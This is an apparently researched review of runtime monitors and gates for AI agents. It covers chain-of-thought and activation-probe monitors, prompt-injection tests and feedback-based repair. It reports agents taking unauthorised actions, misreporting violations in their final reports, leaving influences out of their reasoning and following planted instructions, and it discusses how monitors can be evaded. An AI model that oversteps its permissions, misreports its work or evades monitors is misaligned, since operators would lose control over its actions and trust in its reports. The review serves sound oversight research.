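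Zanolini concedes that models may be unnecessary for checking payments. If three rule engines each check a payment against a separate structured record, and two approvals are enough, an attacker who forges one record can get only one approval for a false payment, while a correct payment still gets two. In general, withstanding *b* forged records requires 2*b* + 1 independent records. But in this test, only the vendor record was a table with fields. Finding the amount in an email or on a web page requires a reader that can make mistakes. Also, three systems that draw on the same upstream feed count as only one source.

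### False, outdated and missing records

A gate that looks up a record depends on that record being accurate. Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the task record behind their gate by marking unfinished steps as done and dropping prerequisites. Success fell from 98% to 72% with about 0.8 expected corruptions per run, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5, which was far worse than agents did with no gate. A company with an outdated list of verified accounts would likewise consistently block good payments and approve bad ones.

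A correct record can also change after the gate reads it and before the tool acts. For example, the gate confirms Harlow Paper's account at 10:00, someone edits the directory at 10:01, and the tool pays at 10:02. This weakness is known in computer security as time of check to time of use, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that combining three countermeasures reduced such flaws in *Mind the Gap*'s tests from 12% of runs to 8%.

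One remedy is to note the record's version number at the first check and refuse the payment if that number has changed. But the version number also changes when a clerk corrects Harlow Paper's telephone number. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares this remedy with rechecking the facts behind the decision at the moment of the write. For a payment, that means comparing the account numbers again as the money leaves, which catches a changed account but ignores a changed telephone number. If the payment system can compare and pay in one indivisible step, no edit can occur between the comparison and the payment.

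Some actions include nothing that a rule can compare with the environment. *Look Before You Leap* gives the example of an instruction to insert text after line 12 of a file. If the file has changed, the text that was on line 12 may have moved, and nothing in the instruction would show this. If the tool also required the text of line 12, a rule could compare it with the file. An apology to a supplier or a new clause in a contract is harder to check, because no record lists the right wording. Zanolini points out that even a payment that matches every source may be a duplicate, so the gate also needs its log of past invoices.

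Reading a local database usually takes milliseconds, while a supplier's statement may take weeks to arrive. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) holds an action's effects until more evidence appears, which adds only one or two milliseconds of processing per operation, not counting the wait. The access these checks require may be a greater drawback than the delay. The invoice gate originally needed only three arguments and a list. It now needs to read purchase orders, bank records and suppliers' accounts, and anyone who breaks into it can read them too. Read-only credentials at least prevent an intruder from using the gate to move money.

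The operator also has to decide what happens when a lookup fails. Reddy and colleagues let a call proceed if the gate's own code crashed, so that faults in the gates would not block good work. Zanolini counted a missing or unreadable verdict as a refusal. Refusing is usually safer for payments, but then the company can't pay anyone while the purchase-order database is down.

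## Adding access to the agent's reasoning and internal state

Outside records such as purchase orders can show what the company owes, but not why the agent is making a payment. Evidence of the agent's reasons has to come from the agent itself. A harness that receives the model's written reasoning can pass it to the monitor, and whoever runs the model can record its activations. A fixed rule can search the written reasoning, but a monitor that reads activations is no longer a fixed rule-based monitor.

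### Searching the reasoning for warning signs

Sometimes the failure is visible in the agent's reasoning. In one run from Fayyazi and colleagues, the agent read that nobody was allowed to stop the reserved cluster, wrote that it needed permission, and then stopped it without asking.

A plain word search could catch some cases like this. The researchers used word lists to search the reasoning behind violations by agents that had already read the deciding fact. Depending on the model, the agent mentioned authorisation in some form in 91% to 100% of these violations. Explicit warnings such as "not allowed" or "unauthorized" were less common, appearing in 76% of violations for the models Muse and Qwen3.8, 47% for Gemma-4 and 33% for gpt-oss. The paper does not report how often the same words precede authorised actions. An agent that checks its permissions and finds that it has them will also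 write about permissions, so the broader list would probably raise many false alarms.

A language model can interpret the meaning of an agent's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared language-model monitors in 24 test environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that read only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor.

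Access to an agent's reasoning helps a monitor only if that reasoning is connected to the agent's actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this with two small Qwen models that had to move files while respecting locks that changed over time. It replaced the agents' reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value, and the agents acted on the replacement even though their own history contradicted it. Most of the reduction in forbidden commands came from reasoning written at the moment of action, so a monitor probably needs that text most.

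### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

An agent's reasoning can shape an action and still omit something else that influenced the action. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied open-weight models given misleading hints. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, the model did not acknowledge the hint in its reasoning or its answer. The reasoning was still much better evidence than the answer, because a monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

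One explanation for such omissions is that the model has already settled on its answer and writes the reasoning afterwards as a justification. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, ruled this out by studying medical diagnoses that a model almost never got right without reasoning. They compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient. If it is right in 50% of runs with the fact and 40% without it, then at least

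(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20%

of the correct answers given with the fact depended on it. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses and a clinical attribute at least 24%, yet the model almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues expect a model's reasoning to reveal more when the model has to think about the relevant matter for many steps in a row, but this is still a hypothesis. If they are right, an agent's reasoning would be more likely to reveal that it is planning an elaborate fraud than that it slightly prefers a particular supplier.

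Newer models may also write less reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. For most reasoning lengths, monitors could infer less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, but in two environments the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. Monitors that read Astra's reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions.

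An operator may not receive the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers developers the raw reasoning, a model-written summary, or neither, while OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries. A rule that searches a summary for "unauthorized" will miss the word if the summarising model left it out. Providers can monitor more than their customers can, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now monitors all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour.

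### A weighted sum of activations

Activations exist even when the model writes no reasoning. For each word or piece of a word, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. A linear readout, also called a probe, combines such a list into a single score:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the activations, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are weights and *b* is a constant. The monitor raises an alarm when *s* exceeds a threshold. For example, with three activations of 2, −1 and 4, weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.25, and *b* = 0, the score would be 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which would raise an alarm if the threshold were 0.8.

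To find the weights, a developer collects runs, labels each case as a failure or correct work, and records the activations. Fayyazi and colleagues' method takes the difference between the average activations in violations and in correct actions, then adjusts for how the activations normally vary. Their correct examples included the same critical action taken with authorisation. Otherwise the readout might have flagged any attempt to stop a cluster, whether or not the agent had permission. They set the threshold to flag 10% of authorised critical actions in their development data.

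*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to 2016, when researchers used it to find out what information a network's layers contained. Developers of safety monitors like it because the model has already computed the activations, so the readout adds very little computation. They can also use a readout to look for unintentional mistakes. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) fits one to tell correct tool calls from incorrect ones, using the activations at the end of each call.

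Activations can sound like privileged access to what the agent is really thinking, but Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proves that they contain no extra information about a failure if the monitor already has everything from which the model computed them. Write *Y* for whether a failure occurs, *A* for the activations and *O* for all the text the model has processed. The model's weights are fixed, so *O* determines *A*, and therefore

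*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

Once *O* is known, *A* provides no further information about *Y*. A monitor that made perfect use of the full text would therefore never need the activations. Activations may still help real monitors, either because they use the text imperfectly or because they receive only part of it.

### Forecasting a violation

Researchers usually report how well a readout ranks cases, using a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen correct case, with a tie counting as half:

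AUROC = P(*s* of failure > *s* of correct case) + ½ P(the two are equal)

Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure scores higher than the correct case in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Fayyazi and colleagues used this measure on CAPE-Bench, where matched tasks differ only in the fact that decides whether an action is authorised. They fitted readouts for four open-weight agents and compared them with two monitors that read text. One was a trained classifier, and the other was a language model that read the agent's history and reasoning without special training:

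| Comparison | Activations | Text classifier | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the deciding fact appears | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| At the decision, all correct actions | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| At the decision, other kinds of action only | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| At the decision, same action with authorisation | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

Just after the deciding fact appeared, the readout scored 0.58, slightly ahead of both text monitors but not much better than guessing. Most violations came at least one step later, and the agent may not yet have formed a plan.

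"At the decision" means after the agent has written its reasoning and before it writes the tool call. At that point, the readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the agent, and 7% to 14% of authorised critical actions. The text monitors did about as well, and the model reading the reasoning did slightly better than the readout on the actions that both scored. Two actions before the decision, the text classifier was also ahead of the readout, at 0.71 against 0.66.

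The readout was best at separating violations from unrelated actions. It did worse than both text monitors at separating violations from the same actions done with authorisation, because the permission appears in the text. Its main advantage when a decision is being made is speed. Scoring an action from activations took less than a tenth of a second, while a call to the monitoring model took about 33 seconds.

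### When the agent avoids writing about permissions

In another test, the researchers told agents that a monitor would flag any reasoning about permissions and that they should write only about technical steps. The activation readout then scored highest, at 0.81, in predicting whether an agent that had committed a violation would misrepresent it in its final report. The model reading the reasoning scored 0.65. The trained text classifier scored 0.78, and its difference from the readout could be due to chance.

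Under the same instruction, the model reading the reasoning was better than the activation readout at catching the violation itself, flagging 96% of violating steps at the decision compared with the readout's 85%. Many agents apparently still wrote enough about their plans for a reader to recognise them.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a second case in which reading an agent's activations worked better than reading its reasoning. The agents held a secret that they might leak, and the activation readout rated each call just before the agent began to write. With gpt-oss as the agent, two monitors that read the reasoning for the same call scored 0.60 and 0.36, far below the readout. One of them was GPT-5-nano, a small model, so a stronger model might do better.

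### Using the forecast as a gate

Fayyazi and colleagues then tested whether the forecast could prevent violations. They restarted runs just before an agent had originally acted without authorisation, so violations were much more common than in ordinary runs. A gate scored every tool call the agent proposed. The first time a score exceeded the threshold, the agent had to redo the step while the gate added fixed amounts to the agent's activations to steer it away from violations. Each time a later score exceeded the threshold, the gate held the tool call for an approver's decision.

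| Agent | Violations, no gate | Violations, gate | Authorised work completed, no gate | Authorised work completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% | 9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 7% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Muse | 35% | 20% | 100% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 78% | 60% | 93% | 93.5% |

The approver in this test was simulated and always applied each task's actual permission rule, which a busy manager might not do. Without an approver, steering after every alarm still cut Gemma-4's violations from 68% to 15%, but repeated false alarms reduced the authorised work it completed from 100% to 94%.

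Gating a single step was much less effective. It cut Gemma-4's violations at that step from 41% to 5.5%, but 70% of the violations prevented there occurred within the next six steps. Steering Qwen3.8 whether or not the readout had raised an alarm reduced the share of authorised cases in which it made progress at the decision from 84% to 35%.

A gate that relied on the model reading the agent's reasoning prevented about as many violations at the decision as the gate that relied on activations. An operator who can tolerate the delay may therefore not need activations for this job. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when having the agent try again takes few resources.

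### Good rankings and poor alarms

Like Dubey's statistical alarm, a readout can rank cases well and still catch few failures once a threshold is set. Gao tested this with planted instructions from AgentDojo and an agent based on Qwen 2.5 7B, an older and fairly small model. The agent attempted each case ten times. One readout had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded. Another readout, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10%, raised them in 19% of cases, apparently because the test cases differed from the ones used to set the threshold.

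False alarms also accumulate when a readout checks every action. If each check of correct work has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks is about 40% when the checks are independent, and could be anywhere from 5% to 50% when they are not.

Setting a strict threshold also takes a fair amount of data. A developer who sets it at the highest score among independent correct cases needs at least 59 such cases to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This holds only if the cases in deployment resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

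### New failures and missing facts

Reading a model's activations normally requires access to its weights. A company that rents a commercial model usually lacks that access, so it would have to rely on the provider. Each model also needs its own labelled runs, because the readout's weights are fitted to one network's activations. Monitoring either the agent's reasoning or its activations can fail if the model learns to evade the monitor.

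Even with the right model, a readout may miss kinds of failure absent from its training data. When Fayyazi and colleagues left one family of tasks out of the training data at a time, AUROC on the omitted family averaged 0.81, compared with 0.90 for readouts fitted on all the families. For rules about budgets and service levels, it fell from 0.97 to 0.64.

Calls that followed an attacker's planted instructions were even harder to detect. On AgentDojo, the original readout flagged only 7% of such calls by gpt-oss, at a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless calls. The instructions were signed in the user's name, and the agents treated them as genuine requests. The researchers interpret the readout as detecting an agent's belief that an action is unauthorised, and these agents had no such belief.

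They then refitted the readout on 29 AgentDojo tasks. With the new gate, successful attacks on other tasks fell from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss, while the agents completed about as much ordinary work as before. Refitting can therefore extend the readout to a new kind of failure, but someone first has to collect and label examples.

More examples do not help when the agent has never seen the fact that determines whether an action is allowed. This was often the case when gpt-oss broke the airline's policy in τ²-bench. In one set of runs, two thirds of its forbidden cancellations were for bookings it had never read. The original gate did not help in a later test, where violations occurred in 14.2% of runs without it and 15.0% with it. Refitting the readout on forbidden changes from the airline tasks did not help either.

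The invoice agent could be in the same position. If Harlow Paper's entry in the directory is garbled, neither the agent's reasoning nor its activations contain the correct account number, so the gate still has to look it up.

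## Adding feedback: repair, adaptation and delay

When a gate blocks a payment because the account number is wrong, Harlow Paper still hasn't received its money. Getting the invoice paid takes a loop of measuring something, deciding whether it is wrong, intervening, and measuring again. The second measurement is needed because the first correction may fail. A clerk who retypes the account number can make a new error, which only another comparison with the supplier's details would reveal.

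The intervention can change the current run, for example by sending the agent back to an earlier step, without changing the monitor. It can also change the monitor's rules or its thresholds, such as the 5,000 cap, but a monitor that changes during deployment is no longer fixed.

### Sending the agent back to try again

Dubey used fixed checks to trigger repairs. When a check flagged a run, the software returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step, and the agent continued from there with fresh model calls. The test covered 55 runs that had produced wrong results and used three repeats for each kind of repair. A separate grader had the correct answers and never gave them to the agent.

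Because a language model samples its output, some runs will succeed on a second attempt by luck. Dubey therefore included a control in which the agent started again from the same step without any new information:

| What the agent received | Failures recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% | 14.7 |
| An "adaptive" repair | 21% | 10.6 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |
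| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 5.8 |
| The check's finding, with the values | 36% | 8.1 |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% | 6.4 |

After correction for the five comparisons with the control, naming the failed check was the only repair that was clearly better than a plain second attempt. The two repairs that recovered 36% may also help, but the evidence is weaker. Surprisingly, more detail did not help. The message with the values included the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, yet those messages recovered no more failures than a general instruction to check again.

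Across the test's 120 runs, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73%. It recovered 25 runs and broke none of the correct ones, because the checks had flagged none of them. A plain second attempt would have recovered about nine runs and raised success to about 60%, so roughly a third of the improvement came from trying again. A monitor with many false alarms would do worse, since each false alarm sends a correct run back for another attempt, which might fail.

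The rollback restored only the agent's conversation, which was enough here because the agent had not yet delivered its answer. If the invoice agent has already paid a stranger, rolling back its conversation does not recover the money.

Trying again also fails when the cause lies outside the agent. In a smaller test, Dubey planted five kinds of failure in 25 live runs. The alarm for unusual behaviour went off 21 times, each time followed by a repair attempt. Retrying helped only with abrupt changes of goal, where it worked in four cases out of five. When a tool was broken, the agent fetched the same broken result again. A tool that reads Harlow Paper's invoice as 1,480 instead of 1,840 would probably make the same mistake on a retry.

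In such cases, the best response may be to stop early. After Dubey added a limit on repeated steps, all five looping runs ended after 10 steps instead of 30. When a tool returned a result in an impossible format, the software passed the problem on instead of trying to repair it.

### Acting before failure is unavoidable

Dubey's repair starts after something has gone wrong, whereas the guardrail in *From Refusal to Recovery* is designed to intervene while the agent can still avoid a failure. It adapts the safety filter from control engineering, which has three parts: a monitor, a fallback policy that chooses safer actions, and a switch that replaces the agent's action with the fallback's when the monitor predicts a failure.

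The monitor needs a measure of how close the system is to failure. For a car, this could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, which falls below zero in a collision. Write ℓ(*s*ₜ) for this margin at time *t*, and *z* for what the agent has read and done so far. The value of the agent's situation is

*V*(*z*) = max over policies of [min over *t* of ℓ(*s*ₜ)]

The inner part is the smallest margin the agent will have at any future time if it follows a given policy. The outer part maximizes this margin over all policies. If *V* is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does. The monitor calculates a similar score for each proposed action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

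A shopping cart shows why looking one step ahead is not enough. Suppose a cart contains items costing $25, $20, $20, $15 and $10, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only two items before checkout. Removing the $10 item first brings the total closer to the budget, from $90 to $80, but makes the budget impossible to meet, because the best second removal still leaves $55. If the agent instead removes the $25 item and then a $20 item, the total is $45.

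The researchers trained this guardrail, called ReGuard, by reinforcement learning in simulators, where it could try actions and receive the resulting margins. It is a small language model with one billion parameters, so its verdicts do not come from hand-written rules. In the first test, each system steered a simulated car past obstacles using a description in text:

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
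|---|---|---|
| A filter with access to the simulator's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general models are now old, so the comparison with them is of little use for judging current ones. The result for training on judgements is more useful, because it suggests that a model's judgement of whether an action looked safe was a poor substitute for measuring what happened. However, ReGuard's monitor detected only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback policy could not recover, which is a serious weakness.

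The researchers then used ReGuard to protect other language models that were driving simulated cars. It achieved the highest success rate with every model, including models it had not been trained with. They compared it with a classifier, built like Llama Guard, that was trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation when it detected danger. The cars reached the goal no more often than without it. Adding a fallback policy barely helped, because the classifier's alarms came too late for any policy to avoid the crash.

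ReGuard also kept seven of eight shopping carts within a $50 budget. The untrained version of the same small model managed five, and GPT-4o managed seven without special training, so this test gives little evidence about the method's value.

In the third setting, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver, which raised the driver's success rate from 45% to 64%. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, success rose from 26% to 42%. But ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver and didn't measure whether it could work out that action itself.

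This method needs a simulator that reliably detects when something has gone wrong, and few accounts departments have one. But a fixed rule can account for future consequences without any training when simple arithmetic is enough to calculate them. Suppose the account holds 20,000 and the company must pay wages of 15,000 tomorrow. A rule that subtracts the wages first would allow a payment of 4,800 today but block a further 1,840, although the account holds enough for both.

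### Limits that only tighten

The second kind of feedback adjusts the monitor's thresholds. In RiskGate, the system that Marín and Chaudhary propose, one reason for doing so is drift in the agent's behaviour. RiskGate compares the agent's recent mix of actions with a reference mix. If *q*(*i*) is the usual share of actions of type *i* and *p*(*i*) is the recent share, the drift in bits is

*D* = Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ [*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*)]

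This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two mixes are the same. Suppose an agent's calls are normally 70% lookups, 20% transfers and 10% account changes. The drift is about 0.04 bits if the recent shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and about 0.16 bits if they are 50%, 40% and 10%. One of the paper's worked examples has a similar reference mix and a threshold of 0.085 bits. At that threshold, RiskGate would allow actions under the first recent mix and block them under the second.

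RiskGate sets the threshold by simulating 5,000 sets of actions from the reference mix and finding the drift that only 0.5% of them exceed. It does this separately for tool calls and transaction outcomes, which keeps the combined false-alarm rate at or below about 1% per check. But the simulation draws each action independently, while a real agent's actions come in sequences, such as a lookup followed by a payment, so the real rate could be higher. The measure also ignores amounts and recipients, so an agent that starts paying the wrong supplier at its usual rate shows no drift.

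A component called Autopilot changes RiskGate's limits. If *u* is the list of current limits, Autopilot may choose only

a new list *u*′ with every limit *u*′ ≤ *u*, or STOP

This rule exists for security, because if a controller could relax a limit by itself, an attacker might manipulate it into doing so. Marín and Chaudhary prove that Autopilot always has a permitted option, because stopping is always permitted. The proof does not show that the agent can keep working.

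When limits can only tighten, the effects of false alarms also add up. If the payment cap followed the same rule, five false alarms that each lowered it by 10% would reduce it from 5,000 to about 2,950. Restoring it would take a person or, in RiskGate, a separate and slower component that learns thresholds from past outcomes.

RiskGate also forecasts when the agent will reach a limit. It combines several safety margins into one index, fits a straight line to the last 50 values, and extends the line to zero. In a hypothetical example about loan applications, a fairness margin shrinks while the others stay at safe levels. At application 300, RiskGate forecasts that the agent will reach a limit after another 1,219 applications, but the agent would breach the fairness limit after another 181. An overestimate like this is less safe than an underestimate, although Marín and Chaudhary call such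 errors conservative. In the example, a separate check on the fairness margin triggers the intervention.

Because the paper contains no empirical evaluation, there is no evidence yet that this design catches more failures than a fixed monitor.

### New rules after an incident

*AIR* (2026) describes a system that adds rules after incidents. Users write incident-response rules, each specifying when it applies, how to recognise an incident, and how to contain the damage and recover. After every step the agent takes, AIR checks the environment's state and the agent's recent activity against the relevant rules. If it finds an incident, it carries out the containment and recovery actions, then derives a new guardrail rule from the incident and checks the agent's later plans against that rule.

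Suppose the payment tool switches from dollars to pounds, and an incident rule finds a payment in pounds in the bank's records. The system could suspend the tool and ask the bank to return the money. It could then add a guardrail that rejects any plan that pays an invoice without first checking the tool's currency. The first wrong payment would still go out, but the guardrail could prevent a second.

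This lets the system use a failure it detected late to prevent the next one, but only if someone has already written a check that recognises the first failure. If no check compares the currencies, the company receives no alarm and the system has no incident to derive a rule from.

A rule drawn from a single incident can also be too broad, for example by rejecting every payment to the supplier involved. Replaying the new rule on records of correct work, as Yu and colleagues did, would help catch this. Old rules also need review, because their errors accumulate. If each of 100 incidents adds a rule that blocks 0.1% of correct requests, and the errors are independent, the rules together block about 9.5% of correct requests.

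### Blocked actions leave no outcome

To adjust thresholds or rules sensibly, an operator needs to know which past verdicts were right. The operator often finds out eventually whether allowing a payment was right, perhaps when the supplier complains, but a blocked payment never happens and so produces no such evidence. If the gate blocks 100 large payments, its log looks the same whether 90 of them were genuine or all 100 were fraudulent.

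If the system treats its own blocks as evidence of bad behaviour, it can become steadily stricter. Marín and Chaudhary describe how this could harm a group about which the system has little data. Sparse data lead to strict thresholds, which lead to more blocks, which the system counts as further anomalies. Although no rule in their loan example mentions any demographic attribute, an adaptive threshold raises the share of minority applicants it blocks from 12% to 38% over 500 applications, while the share for everyone else stays at 12%.

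The operator can break this cycle by investigating a random sample of blocks. A clerk could choose 20 blocked payments at random and phone the suppliers. If 18 of the bills are genuine, the rule is blocking far more good payments than bad ones. The sample has to be random because complaints would leave out suppliers who have not noticed a missing payment.

### Corrections that hide the fault

A successful correction can also remove the evidence that anything needs correcting. Suppose a faulty import corrupts ten account numbers in a directory every day, and a clerk repairs all ten every evening. A manager who counts the wrong numbers each morning finds none and may conclude that the import works. If the clerk then takes ten days off, the directory will have 100 wrong numbers by the end.

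Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe the same problem in agents. A controller that keeps an agent's measured risk near its normal level also suppresses the signal a monitor would use to detect misbehaviour. They propose recording what the agent attempts before any block or correction changes it. For the directory, this means counting the clerk's repairs as well as the remaining errors. A system that reruns failed tasks should likewise log the first failure, or a broken tool could appear to work because the second attempt usually succeeds.

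The solution assumes that the controller's interventions do not change what the agent attempts. That assumption fits language models poorly, because a blocked agent may try something else.

A correction can also look like a new fault. Part of RiskGate's index is the gap between the drift and its threshold, divided by the threshold. With a drift of 0.042 bits and a threshold of 0.085, this is about 0.5. If Autopilot tightens the threshold to 0.06, the result falls to 0.3, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their forecast cannot distinguish such a fall from real deterioration. The first tightening could therefore help trigger another.

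### Why delayed corrections can overshoot

Feedback that arrives late can make an error worse. Let *x*(*t*) be the amount by which the company has overpaid Harlow Paper in month *t*, with a negative number meaning that it has paid too little. Each month the company adjusts its next payment by a fraction *k* of the overpayment:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*) = (1 − *k*)·*x*(*t*)

The error shrinks as long as 1 − *k* is between −1 and 1, which means that *k* can be anything between 0 and 2. Now suppose the supplier's statement is always a month old:

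*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−1)

A solution of the form *x*(*t*) = λᵗ must satisfy λ² − λ + *k* = 0. When *k* is above 1/4, both values of λ are complex numbers of size √*k*, so the error shrinks only if *k* is below 1, which is half the limit without the one-month delay.

The table starts from an overpayment of 100 that has already lasted a month:

| Statement | *k* | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
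|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.2 | −20 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A month old | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | −25 | −25 | −13 | 0 |
| A month old | 1 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A month old | 1.2 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 | 129 |

A *k* of 1.2 almost removes the error in two months when the statement is current, but it produces growing swings when the statement is old, because the company is still correcting an overpayment it has already recovered. Corrections have to be smaller when the information is older, and the limit on *k* falls to about 0.62 if the statement is two months old.

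Delays like this are common when a system learns from outcomes. Marín and Chaudhary note that the outcome of a fraud investigation may arrive hours or months after the decision. A controller that changes a payment cap every week, using outcomes that are three months old, would make about 12 changes before it received any outcomes from the first. If the cap can only tighten, it will not swing back and forth, but it may end up far too low. The original invoice gate avoids this problem because it checks each request immediately and never adjusts itself.

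### Reacting in time

A loop can also be stable and still act too late. Nagaraj and Lee analyse an agent whose behaviour drifts steadily towards a limit. On average, the time needed to detect the drift plus the time needed to react must be shorter than the time the agent takes to reach the limit. They estimate the average detection time as

Δ × [½ + ln(1/*α*)/*I*]

where Δ is the time between readings, *α* is the tolerated false-alarm level, and *I* measures how much each reading reveals about the change.

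In their example, a trading agent's leverage starts rising and will reach its limit in 20 seconds. The monitor takes ten readings a second, with *α* = 0.001 and *I* = 0.2. Because each reading is noisy, it needs about 35 of them to detect the rise, which takes 3.5 seconds. Reacting takes another 0.05 seconds, so the monitor acts well before leverage reaches the limit. If it took a reading every 30 seconds, 35 readings would take more than 17 minutes. By the same formula, the readings must be less than about 0.57 seconds apart for the monitor to act in time. The example uses illustrative numbers, but it shows that an accurate monitor can fail because it takes readings too rarely.

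### Harm that happens at once

Some actions leave no time to react. Nagaraj and Lee model an irreversible event, such as a completed trade or a sent message, that takes no time and occurs at random at an average rate Λ. They assume that nothing the monitor does during the run can change Λ. The number of events in a period *T* then follows a Poisson distribution with mean Λ*T*, and the probability of at least one is

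1 − e^(−Λ*T*)

The formula has no term for the monitor, so adding monitors or making them faster doesn't change the probability. If such an event happens once in 1,000 days on average, the chance of at least one in a year is 31%. Removing enough of the agent's permissions to halve Λ lowers that chance to 17%.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, which is too strong if taken literally. The assumption implies that even switching the agent off would not reduce the chance of a harmful action. It also leaves out warning signs. If an agent behaves strangely for an hour before it deletes a database, a monitor could stop it during that hour. The argument supports only the narrower claim that a monitor cannot prevent a harmful event if that event is the first thing it detects.

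This is an argument for gates. Nagaraj and Lee count a hard trade-size limit, enforced before an order reaches the exchange, as prevention because the agent cannot send a larger order. The invoice gate's cap likewise prevents payments, but only those above it.

Designers can also make an action take longer. Nagaraj and Lee mention settlement delays, confirmation steps and actions that take effect in stages. If the company holds every payment for 24 hours, a check that takes three hours can still stop a wrong payment. The clerk could use that time to confirm the account number with Harlow Paper. Suppliers would receive their money a day later, but the company would no longer depend entirely on a check that runs in milliseconds.

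### When late detection is enough

Holding every action for a day would make most agents useless, so operators have to choose which actions to gate or delay. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes three factors for deciding how much real-time detection an agent needs.

The first is the stakes, meaning how serious a failure would be. The report rates access to financial data and changes to critical code as high-stakes, and scheduling and summarising as low-stakes. The second is reversibility. The report lists actions such as financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. The third is the agent's affordances, or what its design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps memories between sessions can fail in less predictable ways than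 one with a fixed workflow.

For the invoice agent, these factors lead to different answers for different actions:

| Action | Can the company undo a mistake? | Is late detection enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a payment summary for a clerk | Yes | Usually |
| Changing a supplier's account number | Yes, but not payments already sent to it | Only before the next payment |
| Paying a supplier | Only if the bank can recall the money | Rarely |
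| Sending a confidential contract outside the company | No | No |

The second row shows that an action can be reversible for a limited time. A wrong account number does no harm until the agent pays that supplier. A nightly comparison with the supplier's own details would catch the error in time if the payment were three weeks away, but not if it were ten minutes away. The operator could make the nightly check sufficient by blocking payments to any account that has changed since the last comparison.

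Memory can shorten the time available to catch an error. If the agent saves a wrong account number in its notes, it may use the number again before anyone reviews the first run. Correcting the directory will not remove the error from the notes.

Not every irreversible action needs a gate, however. If the agent sends a meeting invitation to the wrong colleague, the colleague cannot unread it, but a short apology is usually enough. Partnership on AI gives no numerical thresholds for combining the three factors, so the operator has to judge whether a possible mistake is serious enough to justify the delays and false alarms a gate would add.
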